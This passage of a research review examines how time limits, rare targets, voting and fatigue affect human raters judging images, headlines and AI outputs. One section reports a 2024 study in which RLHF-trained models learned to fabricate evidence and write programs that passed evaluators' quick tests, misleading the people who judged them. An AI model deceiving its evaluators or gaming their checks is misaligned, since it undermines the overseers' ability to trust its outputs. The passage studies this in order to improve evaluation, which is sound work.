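Several of these experiments relied on aggregation to repair the errors of individual workers. Whether that works depends on how far the workers make the same errors. In the earlier example of subtle harm from the accumulation model, a rater with four units of time was right 84% of the time, and a rater with one unit 69%. Suppose five of the fast raters judge each item and the majority decides. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

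10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four or all five raters are right. At p = 0.69 they add up to about 82%, close to the slow rater's 84%.

If all five fail on the same items, the vote stays at 69%. Real teams probably fall in between. The middle row of the table assumes that all five get the same fifth of the items wrong and that their errors on the rest are independent.

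| Errors | One fast rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| A fifth of items fool everybody | 69% | 78% | 80% |
| All shared | 69% | 69% | 69% |

With a fifth of the items beyond everybody, no number of raters can take the majority above 80%.

Krishna and colleagues made errors more independent by shuffling the images for each worker. A worker may overlook a dog because another dog appeared just before it, but the next worker, who sees a different order, will probably catch it. It also helped that workers looking for people eating breakfast reacted to different things, some to bowls of cereal and others to eggs. With ten workers per image instead of five, the hit rate rose to 96%, matching the usual method with half the labour or less. Shuffling can't help with an image that nobody recognizes as a dog in a tenth of a second.

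Aggregation takes more total time when items are long, because every rater has to read them. Suppose each unit of judging time is one minute and reading the item takes two. One slow rater then needs six minutes, two to read and four to judge, while five fast raters need three minutes each, or fifteen in total, to achieve slightly less. Dog pictures take almost no time to read, which is one reason splitting the work among many people suits them well.

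Voting also discards information, because a rater who is nearly certain counts the same as one who is guessing. In the accumulation model, if four fast raters could report their running totals, the sum would be exactly as accurate as one slow rater's judgement. Confidence ratings might recover some of the accuracy that voting loses, if hurried raters know how unsure they are.

Maddalena's fourth experiment tested the trade-off between the number of workers and the time each had. It divided 150 seconds of work on each document in ten ways, from 25 people with six seconds each to three people with 50. Agreement for American workers was 0.54 with 25 people at six seconds, 0.61 with five people at 30 seconds, and 0.48 with three people at 50 seconds. For Indian workers it was 0.38, 0.50 and 0.49. Results for the settings in between vary irregularly, so the exact best split is uncertain, but in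 both groups five people with 30 seconds each did better than 25 people with six.

A safety team could also drop the majority rule and flag an item if any of the five raters flags it. If the raters don't lean towards either answer and their errors are independent, this would catch more than 99% of subtle harm. It would also flag 84% of the harmless items, so someone else would have to review most of the queue.

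### True and false headlines

Judging whether a claim is true is closer to safety evaluation than finding a dog is. In the headline experiment by Sultan and colleagues, the six-second limit lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Estimated sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17, and the researchers' analysis leaves little doubt that the fall is real. In a queue of 1,000 headlines, the limit would add about 31 errors to the 273 expected without it.

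That is a modest loss for a limit shorter than the median unhurried judgement. Part of the reason may be that participants could read a headline in a second or two and then either knew something about the story or did not. The result was probably also affected by the choice of headlines. Sultan and colleagues removed those that earlier participants had found unusually easy or hard, for which the theory predicts the smallest losses. An ordinary mixture might therefore show an even smaller average effect. Without those headlines, the study also cannot show whether time pressure impairs the detection of subtle falsehoods more than blatant ones. The analysis excluded the 2% of timed answers that arrived late, which a firm's software might have counted as lost tasks.

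Participants under the time limit flagged fewer false headlines and wrongly rejected more true ones, with accuracy falling about equally for both. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) found a more worrying pattern. Participants first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, then could revise their answers without either constraint. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer false headlines. They believed true ones about as often as before.

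If calling a headline false counts as flagging it, hurrying people in this experiment lowered the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate. Lower sensitivity combined with a higher criterion produces this pattern, which is easy to mistake for leniency. The second look cannot fully explain why answers improved, because a separate group's answers, given only once and without pressure, were also better than the hurried first answers.

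Because participants in the experiment by Bago and colleagues had a mental task as well as a deadline, it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the deadline. The task might also explain why the two studies differ, since participants in the study by Sultan and colleagues had only a time limit. Safety raters who must keep a long policy in mind while reading also have a mental load, so in that respect the experiment by Bago and colleagues may be closer to their work.

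In both studies, participants favoured headlines that suited their politics, but no more under time pressure than with unlimited time. Sultan and colleagues also found that people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking kept their advantage under the time limit. Participants tended to believe headlines they recognized, but slightly less so when time was limited. These results suggest that, for politically contested content, a short timer adds errors without strengthening existing political leanings.

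### Passages too long to read in time

Unlike participants in the headline studies, those in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) did not have time to read the whole item. They had 90 seconds to answer a two-option question about a passage of roughly 5,000 words, usually a science fiction story, which would take about 21 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The researchers wanted to test whether written arguments for each option would help people who could not simply check the answer themselves. The arguments did not help, but short quotations chosen by someone who had read the whole passage did. People answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly with the passage alone and nearly three-quarters with the quotations, compared with the half expected from guessing.

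In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues also tried limits of 60 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference. This does not show that time hardly matters for such questions, because a person reading at normal speed gets through only about 5% of the passage in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. The researchers themselves thought that 120 seconds might be too short to show an effect. They also lengthened the limits from one round to the next, while many of the same people took part, so the comparison mixes extra time with practice.

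Many participants did not use all their time. In the main experiment, the median answer to a question with no quotations came after 69 seconds, 21 seconds before the deadline. Participants earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so anyone who doubted that another 20 seconds would help had a reason to guess and move on. Participants whose average time was longer were no more accurate.

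The same experiment shows a weakness of seeded items. Parrish and colleagues checked that participants were paying attention by mixing in questions they could answer within the time limit, for example by searching the passage for an exact quotation. The median participant got 89% of these right. A manager who used such questions to monitor quality would conclude that the workforce was conscientious, and would miss that the same people got about a third of the real questions wrong when they had only the passage.

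Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used the same kind of passage to study how people evaluate AI output. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model guides the training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer and its supporting argument, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They did not know whether the model had undergone this training.

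| Task | Limit | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 3 minutes | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The training barely improved the outputs, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. Models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions with both the original and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

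Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results cannot show how many of these errors a longer limit would have prevented. The results also don't show that hurried labels taught the models to mislead, because misleading answers appeared even in a version of the question task where the reward model had learned from people who worked without a limit. The programming task is more suggestive. A pilot had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, and the model learned to satisfy a quick check. The models were small by today's standards, with seven billion parameters, and the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

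Majority voting would not have fixed these evaluators' errors. If each of five people has a 65% chance of approving a wrong answer, and their errors are independent, the majority approves it 76% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever most people tend to think, so it leads to more wrong approvals when a typical rater is more likely than not to be fooled.

### When a time limit does little harm

The share of their usual time that people lose to a limit is a poor guide to how much accuracy they lose. Workers looking for dogs had a fifteenth of their usual time and missed 5 more in every 100. People judging headlines lost 3 percentage points with a limit only slightly below their usual time. How much of the answer people can get at first sight matters more, and researchers can measure that. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes a test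 of image generators that varies how briefly people see each picture, to find the point at which fakes pass for real. People need longer to spot subtle fakes than crude ones, which they can recognise at a glance.

People also need more time to confirm that something is absent than to notice that it is present. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to react to every picture that did not contain a dog, the hit rate at a tenth of a second was 31%, compared with 94% for spotting dogs. They had to show each picture for half a second, five times as long, to bring it up to 90%. A rater who flags a chatbot answer needs to have found only one dangerous thing in it. To pass the answer responsibly, the rater has to have looked everywhere that a danger might be. A timer can therefore be generous for recognizing a bloody photograph and far too short for clearing a page of medical advice. (Luggage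 screeners face the same difficulty with every bag they let through.)

When two time limits give similar accuracy, both may be long enough or both may be too short. Workers judging relevance did about as well with 15 seconds as with 30 because most of them needed no more than 15. Workers answering questions about a long story also did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120, but only because neither limit gave them time to read it. Only a comparison with workers who have no time limit can show which explanation is right. A firm that tested two- and three-minute timers on a task that takes ten minutes could easily choose the shorter one and wrongly believe that the limit had not reduced accuracy.

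Short time limits are safer when nobody has shaped the items to pass a quick inspection. Under a deadline, people rely on shortcuts, such as the look of a dog's ears or the source of a headline, which keep working as long as the items stay the same. But a user who wants to evade moderation will learn which words attract attention, and a model trained on approval can learn to produce answers that look good without being good. Raters may then miss more harm each month under a time limit that worked well when a firm first tested it, even though they are working as before.

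## Search experiments: are rare and subtle targets missed more often?

Harmful items are a small minority in most safety queues, whereas the experiment by Sultan and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false headlines. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the first experiment to measure it. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

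Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, showed 141 students displays of 24 small shapes and asked whether one was a T. The other shapes resembled an L. When half the displays contained a T, the students found 58% of the Ts. When only one display in ten contained a T, they found 40%, although the displays were no harder. False alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4% of the displays without a T.

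A firm that tests its raters on a set in which half the items are harmful could therefore overestimate their performance on the real queue. If raters' hit rates dropped as the students' did, a firm with 100 harmful items in a queue of 1,000 would expect its raters to catch 58, based on the test, but they would catch only 40. People also vary widely at such tasks. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment with rare targets in which 3 of 40 participants found none of them and 8 found them all.

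### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two thresholds: the criterion for calling something a target, and the quitting threshold, which is how long the searcher looks before giving up. When targets are rare, the searcher wants more evidence and gives up sooner. A moderator whose last fifty posts were all harmless might dismiss an ambiguous phrase or stop reading halfway through a post.

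Peltier and Becker's results show signs of both. Students took 6.5 seconds on average to report that a display had no T when half the displays had one, but only 4.9 seconds when a tenth did. Finding a T took 3.7 seconds either way. Students who searched for longer before answering "absent" also tended to be more accurate with rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that eye-tracking studies also found that people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer.

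However, shorter searches alone don't seem to explain the drop in false alarms. The students found 31% fewer of the Ts. If they had only inspected 31% less of each display, false alarms should have fallen by a similar proportion, to about 1.4%. They fell to 0.4%, which suggests that students also wanted more evidence before answering "present". Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues studied constantly changing displays in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024). Searchers never have to decide when to stop searching these displays, so early quitting cannot directly explain the misses there.

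Caruso and colleagues combined results from 29 publications. Low prevalence raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include. The averages also don't show how much of the shift comes from a higher criterion and how much from ending the search sooner, because someone who stops early flags fewer items of every kind, which can look just like a higher criterion.

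Throughput pressure should directly lower the quitting threshold. In theory, it should also make rarity cause more misses, because a rater with weaker evidence has more reason to choose the answer that is usually right. The table applies the formula for the best criterion to a rater whose only goal is to get as many items right as possible.

| Share of items that are harmful | Hit rate at d′ = 2 | Hit rate at d′ = 1 |
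|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 69% |
| 10% | 46% | 4% |

When half the items are harmful, a hurried rater who loses half their sensitivity misses 15 more of every 100 harmful items. When a tenth are harmful, the rater misses about 42 more and passes almost everything. Real people adjust their criterion less than the formula assumes. The average hit and false-alarm rates in Peltier and Becker's experiment imply that it rose by about 0.5, a little over half the increase the formula gives.

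Caruso and colleagues expected short time limits to enlarge the shift in criterion, but found no clear sign that they do. They note that experiments with strict deadlines often use simpler displays, which could hide the effect. It is therefore still unclear whether rarity and haste worsen each other's effects.

Nor does slowing people down reliably undo the effect. Peltier and Becker list forced slower responses among several remedies that failed to improve the detection of rare targets, while Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which delaying people's answers did reduce the criterion shift. (Another approach is to add known targets to the queue, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.)

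### Luggage screening with half the time

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested how a time limit changes a search. They asked 45 people with no screening experience to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Half the images contained a weapon. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, after which participants moved a small window over it with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each bag the participants inspected.

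| | Ten seconds | Five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Share of the image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Extra time spent on bags without a weapon | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Extra area uncovered in bags without a weapon | 22.7 points | 16.8 points |

The last two rows compare bags without a weapon to bags with one. Because confirming that a bag is harmless takes longer, the time limit mostly cut short the searches that found nothing. The hurried group moved the window about 30% faster, but this didn't make up for having half the time. Rieger and colleagues conclude that these participants declared bags harmless on less evidence.

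Under the shorter time limit, accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 on bags without one. The difference could be due to chance, but a separate analysis found that the shorter limit made participants less ready to report a weapon. Counting a timeout as a "no threat" answer may have contributed to this. Labelling software would create misses in the same way if it passed an item when the timer expired, but not if it sent the item to another rater.

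In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with five seconds were also 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was elsewhere, while those with ten seconds did equally well wherever it was. Similarly, a rater who has learned that dangerous advice usually appears in an answer's numbered steps might skip the closing remarks when time is short, and do fine until a user's question elicits dangerous advice there.

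For half the bags, participants also saw the verdict of an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. They were slightly less accurate with the aid than without it (86.3% against 88.3%), and it did not make hurrying any less harmful to their performance. This is not very surprising, because participants were more accurate on their own than the aid was. A more accurate aid might help hurried raters more.

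### When one problem hides another

An answer can contain two problems, such as an insult in the first line and a wrong dose near the end. The rater will probably notice the insult first, and the time spent on it leaves less time to find the wrong dose.

Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, had 24 participants look for a T among Ls in one display and then in another, with a single time limit for both searches. The mildest limit equalled each person's average time without a limit, and the strictest was one standard deviation shorter. Success in the first search stayed above 80% under every limit, but success in the second fell from about 67% under the mildest limit to 28% under the strictest.

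Participants could abandon a slow first search and try the second for the same number of points, but did so in at most 2% of trials. They succeeded in the second search more often when the first had been quick, so the second seems to have failed mainly because the first had used up the time. Even a limit equal to someone's average working time can therefore leave little time for the last search. Making a target more valuable may help somewhat. In El Iskandarani and Riggs's virtual living room, rewards for finding objects recovered part of the accuracy lost to the time limit.

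These participants knew that the second display contained a T. But a rater who has found an insult doesn't know whether there is anything else to find, and may feel that the job is done. Radiologists who have spotted one abnormality in a scan are more likely to miss another, an effect they call satisfaction of search. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) recounts more than fifty years of radiology research on the subject.

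*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recreated the effect with a task that needs no medical training. Participants searched photographs of dense forest for faint faces, some of which stood out while others blended in. These are a fair stand-in for blatant and subtle harm. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per photograph and found about 95% of the faces that stood out. They found far fewer of those that blended in, and fewer still when the photograph also contained one that stood out.

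| Participants | Hidden face alone | Same face, with an obvious one elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members of the public | 58% | 48% |
| 18 radiologists | 69% | 50% |

Early stopping explains much of this. When members of the public missed a hidden face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious one. People who usually kept looking longer after finding one face also found more of the hidden faces.

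The time limit probably had little to do with the effect among the public, who used only about 19 of their 30 seconds. The radiologists used 27, and Hollingworth and colleagues suggest that time pressure may have made their effect larger, though 18 people are too few to be sure. Everybody worked under the same limit, so the experiment can't show whether haste increases misses more for hidden faces than for obvious ones. The luggage experiment can't show this either, because all its weapons were easy to recognise.

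Earlier studies of radiologists disagree about whether finding one abnormality makes them stop searching too soon. In one that Hollingworth and colleagues describe, adding a conspicuous nodule to chest X-rays made radiologists miss more of the other abnormalities, yet they spent just as long on each image. In another, which used CT scans, they spent 12 seconds less on the slices without the nodule. In a third, which had a 30-second deadline, they looked at images with two abnormalities for less time than at images with one. Researchers have also proposed that a first find makes people look for more of the same kind of thing, or that it occupies attention and memory. If either explanation is right, allowing more time would recover fewer of the missed targets than it would if the cause were stopping too soon.

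Satisfaction of search concerns targets that people know they should look for. *How did I miss that?* deals with a related failure, in which a radiologist looking for pneumonia misses a cancer. A rater checking an answer against a harassment policy could overlook a dangerous dose for the same reason, even if the answer contains no insult to distract them.

Missing the second problem in an answer doesn't change a simple label of safe or harmful, because the rater flags the answer anyway, but it does distort severity ratings. Suppose 100 answers each contain a mild insult and a dangerous dose, and raters perform like the members of the public in the forest experiment. They would miss 52 of the doses, ten more than if the insults had not been there, and rate those answers as mildly rude, though all 52 would still count as hits.

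### Matching faces at a set pace

Some safety judgements are more like comparing an item with a standard than searching for an object. Passport officers make a similar comparison when they check a traveller's face against a photograph. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) gave 80 students 200 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. The required pace varied from ten seconds per pair to two. One display showed how many pairs remained, and another showed whether the student was keeping up. Students could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time later, so the pressure worked like a quota.

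Accuracy on the mismatched pairs fell to 58% at the two-second pace, while accuracy on the matching pairs hardly changed. In a second experiment, with 60 students and 16 mismatches, moving from an eight-second pace to a four-second pace lowered accuracy on mismatches by 11 percentage points, to 54%, and again had no clear effect on matches. A manager might not notice this drop, because when mismatches make up 8% of the pairs, it lowers overall accuracy by less than one point.

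The result is less certain than it looks because each student saw only three or four mismatches at each pace. An earlier study by the same group, *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016), used clearer photographs and equal numbers of matches and mismatches. When the pace got faster during the session, accuracy fell on mismatches. But when the session began at two seconds and slowed to ten, accuracy on matches rose from 81% to 95% while accuracy on mismatches stayed at about 86%, so in that group the faster pace had reduced accuracy on matches rather than mismatches.

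The likely reason is that people answered "same person" more and more often as the session went on, whatever the pace. Fysh and Bindemann saw the same drift in their first experiment, where accuracy on mismatches fell from 74% in the first block to 53% in the last, a larger change than most of the changes due to pace. Half their students had the paces in one order and half in the other, so the drift should not have biased the comparison between paces. When the pace allowed eight seconds per pair, students took only about three, so the slower paces put almost no pressure on them.

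### From pictures to long answers

None of these experiments used AI outputs, so applying the low-prevalence effect to chatbot answers means extrapolating from pictures. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, an experiment on phishing, did use text, but it gave participants 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. That is a far higher proportion of phishing than in most inboxes, so the experiment can't show whether people miss more phishing when it is rare.

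The extrapolation from search experiments is most convincing for raters who don't have time to read the whole answer, because they have to scan for suspicious passages, decide where to look next and choose when to stop, much as a luggage screener does. Experience doesn't protect much against missing rare targets. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect rare fake IDs.

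Text has an order, so a rater with enough time to read to the end can be sure of having covered everything, unlike someone searching a forest for faint faces. But the rater may still miss a wrong dose, which, unlike a T, is not recognisable on sight. Search experiments therefore model how raters miss harm in passages they skip, but provide little evidence about harm that raters read and believe.

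Policy boundaries are also less definite than the shapes of letters. When a category has unclear boundaries and people get no feedback on their answers, they sometimes widen the category as examples become rare, and so flag more. Something similar happened in *Hip fracture or not?*, where novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing. The evidence for that reversal is fairly weak, but it suggests that rarity does not make every judge more lenient.

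Feedback seems to influence which answer people lean towards. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift towards "absent" in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they were right, because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Raters rarely get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Moderators who hear back only about posts they wrongly removed are an exception, because that feedback gives them another reason to pass the next doubtful post.

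Telling raters how much harm to expect may not be enough to reset their expectations. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, trained students to remove explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. Students who had trained with many explosive cylinders went on removing too many harmless ones when there were few, even though the researchers had correctly told them that there would be fewer. The opposite change is more worrying for safety work, when raters used to seeing few harmful items suddenly face many. The students rarely missed an explosive cylinder in any condition, so the experiment gives little reason to expect more misses in that case.

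## Annotation records: speed, fatigue and severity ratings

Annotation platforms usually record how long each judgement takes, so researchers can also look for the effects of haste in ordinary labelling work. Some logs cover weeks, long enough for tiredness and habit to set in. But the raters mostly set their own pace, and whatever slowed a judgement may also have affected whether it was right.

### Why slow judgements are often wrong

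The table shows invented results for a skilled rater and a novice, with the same number of judgements in each row.

| Rater | Items | Time taken without a limit | Accuracy without a limit | Accuracy with a 40-second timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Easy | 20 s | 98% | 98% |
| Novice | Easy | 40 s | 92% | 92% |
| Skilled | Hard | 60 s | 85% | 78% |
| Novice | Hard | 120 s | 65% | 52% |

When raters have no time limit, accuracy falls steadily as they take longer. Judgements that took 40 seconds or less were right 95% of the time, and slower ones 75%. A 40-second timer would lower overall accuracy from 85% to 80%, with the whole loss on hard items, though a manager who saw only this log might expect it to raise accuracy towards 95%. The slow judgements were often wrong because the items were hard or the rater was a novice, and with less time they would have been wrong more often.

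An annotation log can also make working slowly seem more useful than it is. If the raters who know the policy best are also the most patient, the log will show slower judgements to be more accurate, even where the extra time achieved nothing.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty When Reasoning About Content*, varied task difficulty at random and found that difficulty slows people down. In the experiment, 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. They took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, which meant they had to compare other features, such as the topic or the replies. The choices had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether the extra time improved them.

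Single response times are a much weaker guide to difficulty than averages. The features that Davidson varied explained only about 7% of the variation in individual times, even after allowing for each person's usual speed. A moderation team could use averages to learn which kinds of post need longer, but one slow judgement may only be the result of an interruption.

### Fast and slow workers

Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, analysed more than 23,000 judgements by American and Indian crowdworkers, who earned one cent each time they decided whether a web address matched a name in a news article. Very fast and very slow judgements were both less accurate. Americans did best when they took 80 to 1,500 seconds, and Indians when they took 80 to 600. Some of the fastest workers were probably clicking without reading.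 Some of the slowest may have accepted a task and then done something else, since the recorded time ran from acceptance to submission.

The pattern was quite different for individual items. The best judgements on an address for "Switzerland" took 5 to 20 seconds, because workers could see the answer in the address itself. A firm that used the overall pattern to reject every judgement made in under 80 seconds would have discarded these. "Southern Avenue" was more ambiguous, and workers might have had to open the page to be sure.

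Venanzi and colleagues found 13 items with enough judgements to compare time with accuracy. Slower judgements were clearly more accurate for three items and clearly less accurate for two, while the other eight showed no clear relationship. Each item had few judgements, so the individual correlations are rough, but chance alone would usually produce no more than one clear result among 13. The researchers then built an aggregation method that estimates a plausible range of times for each item and gives less weight to workers who often fall outside it. Its labels were up to 11% more accurate than those from existing methods.

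In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers which of 157 household activities appeared in short videos. Workers who took longer found slightly more of the activities (a correlation of 0.227), but the activities they reported were hardly more likely to be there (0.036). Time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much workers found. Sigurdsson and colleagues considered the trend too slight to pursue, but it fits the idea that haste causes misses more than false alarms. The researchers had also used working time to help identify bad workers and bar them from further tasks, which may have weakened the correlation.

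Skilled raters can be both faster and more accurate than unskilled ones. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) asked people to identify fake social network profiles. Chinese computer scientists averaged 23 seconds per profile, less than Chinese crowdworkers, and were far more accurate. On American Facebook profiles, the experts were again more accurate but took longer than the crowdworkers, so a firm could not have used speed alone to decide which group to trust.

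Everyone in that study got faster from one profile to the next. The experts stayed equally accurate, so they were probably getting used to the task. Crowdworkers' accuracy tended to fall, although they judged only 10 or 12 profiles each. They earned a fixed fee for the batch, which gave them a reason to rush, but boredom could have had the same effect.

The weaker groups still did poorly under majority voting. By majority vote, Chinese crowdworkers judged 63% of the fake profiles to be real, compared with 3% for the Chinese experts. Adding more votes made the crowd's misses slightly more common, as one would expect when most raters are fooled. No real Chinese profile got a majority of "fake" votes, so all the crowd's errors after voting were misses.

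### Getting faster over several weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

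The students' speed and agreement changed at different times. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had levelled off. The gaps were also nearly identical for tweets the students agreed on and tweets they didn't. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that speed and quality changed independently.

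That conclusion is too strong, because students who took the same shortcuts could have made more mistakes without disagreeing more often. The log does show that a manager can't use a change in speed to predict a change in agreement.

The students also gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students, which the researchers describe as consistent with working on autopilot. However, even careful labelling produces runs. If tweets with the finished dataset's mixture of labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6. In a random batch split evenly between negative and neutral tweets, it would be 2. A change in the tweets could therefore explain some of the increase.

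The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The students could not see one another's labels, but the number of tweets labelled within a minute suggests that they often worked side by side and might have talked. If they did, agreement in the early batches was artificially high, and part of the later decline came from working apart. The later batches also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines.

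### Fewer flags later in the session

Tiredness might make raters more lenient as well as less consistent. One study in Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), found that annotators became significantly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more items, though Beck describes the effect as small. Without correct answers to compare the labels with, such a decline could mean more misses, fewer false alarms or both.

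An experiment by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) suggests how large such changes could be. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts of the same task, in which each person labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
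| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

In the last two layouts, each question got fewer positive answers when it came in the second half of the session. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by then. But fatigue is not the only explanation, because the annotators had also already seen every tweet and had one chance to object to it.

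The single screen needed the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice. An employer who adopted it to save time could make a model's outputs look less harmful without changing the model or the raters. But the effect is not always in this direction. In an earlier experiment they describe, annotators labelled 40% of tweets offensive on a single screen and 34% or 35% on two screens.

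Layout also matters when one answer takes more work than the other. In another of the dissertation's studies, annotators checked labels they believed an AI system had produced. They were less likely to correct a label if marking it wrong meant supplying the right value. Many safety tasks similarly require a category or written reason when a rater flags an item, but nothing when the rater passes it. A rater paid per item then earns more per hour by passing doubtful items.

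Combining questions can still be worthwhile when the material takes long to read or watch. In the video study, watching a clip took about 14 seconds and answering each question just over one, so workers who answered one question per viewing spent most of their time watching. Sigurdsson and colleagues instead asked up to 52 questions after a single viewing and combined the answers of several workers. This method found 77% of the activities in 3.8 minutes of work per video, compared with 67% in 7.1 minutes for one question per viewing. Individual workers overlook more when given a long list, but the time saved lets other people check the same clip.

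### Timing in a safety dataset

Few public datasets record how long people took to judge the safety of AI outputs. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduces one that does, created to study how different groups of people see safety. In the dataset's more detailed half, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation in a median time of 120 seconds, which works out to 7.5 seconds per question, including the time spent reading.

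Aroyo and colleagues used annotation times to look for careless raters. They calculated how often each person finished in less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time, and combined this with other signs, such as giving every conversation the same label. They excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis. This is a reasonable way to find people who are not reading, but it could also flag an expert who works quickly.

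Safety specialists judged the same conversations. In 30% of them, the specialist's label was "unsafe" while the crowd's majority label was "safe", and the reverse happened in only 4%. With about a hundred raters per conversation, random slips should mostly cancel out, so the crowd must have shared a tendency to pass things that the specialists would flag. Haste could explain this, but so could a different idea of safety or less familiarity with the policy, which the specialists write.

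The paper does not examine whether faster ratings were more lenient. The dataset would allow a fairly good test, because every rater saw the same conversations and specialists also graded how harmful each one was. The test could check whether raters were more lenient when they worked faster than their own usual pace on equally difficult conversations. Even a clear link would not prove that haste caused the leniency, because a rater who sees nothing wrong has less to think about and may finish sooner.

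Such an analysis should include the excluded raters, whose data Aroyo and colleagues also released. Researchers often remove the fastest workers before analysis, for good reasons, but this removes much of the evidence about hurried work. Haste can therefore look less harmful in a cleaned dataset than it is in a firm that keeps everybody's labels.

### When harmful items become rare

As a model improves, its raters see fewer harmful outputs. The low-prevalence effect would then make them miss a larger share of those outputs, but another effect would make them count more outputs as harmful. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that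 they had earlier called purple. The other participants did not change their judgements.
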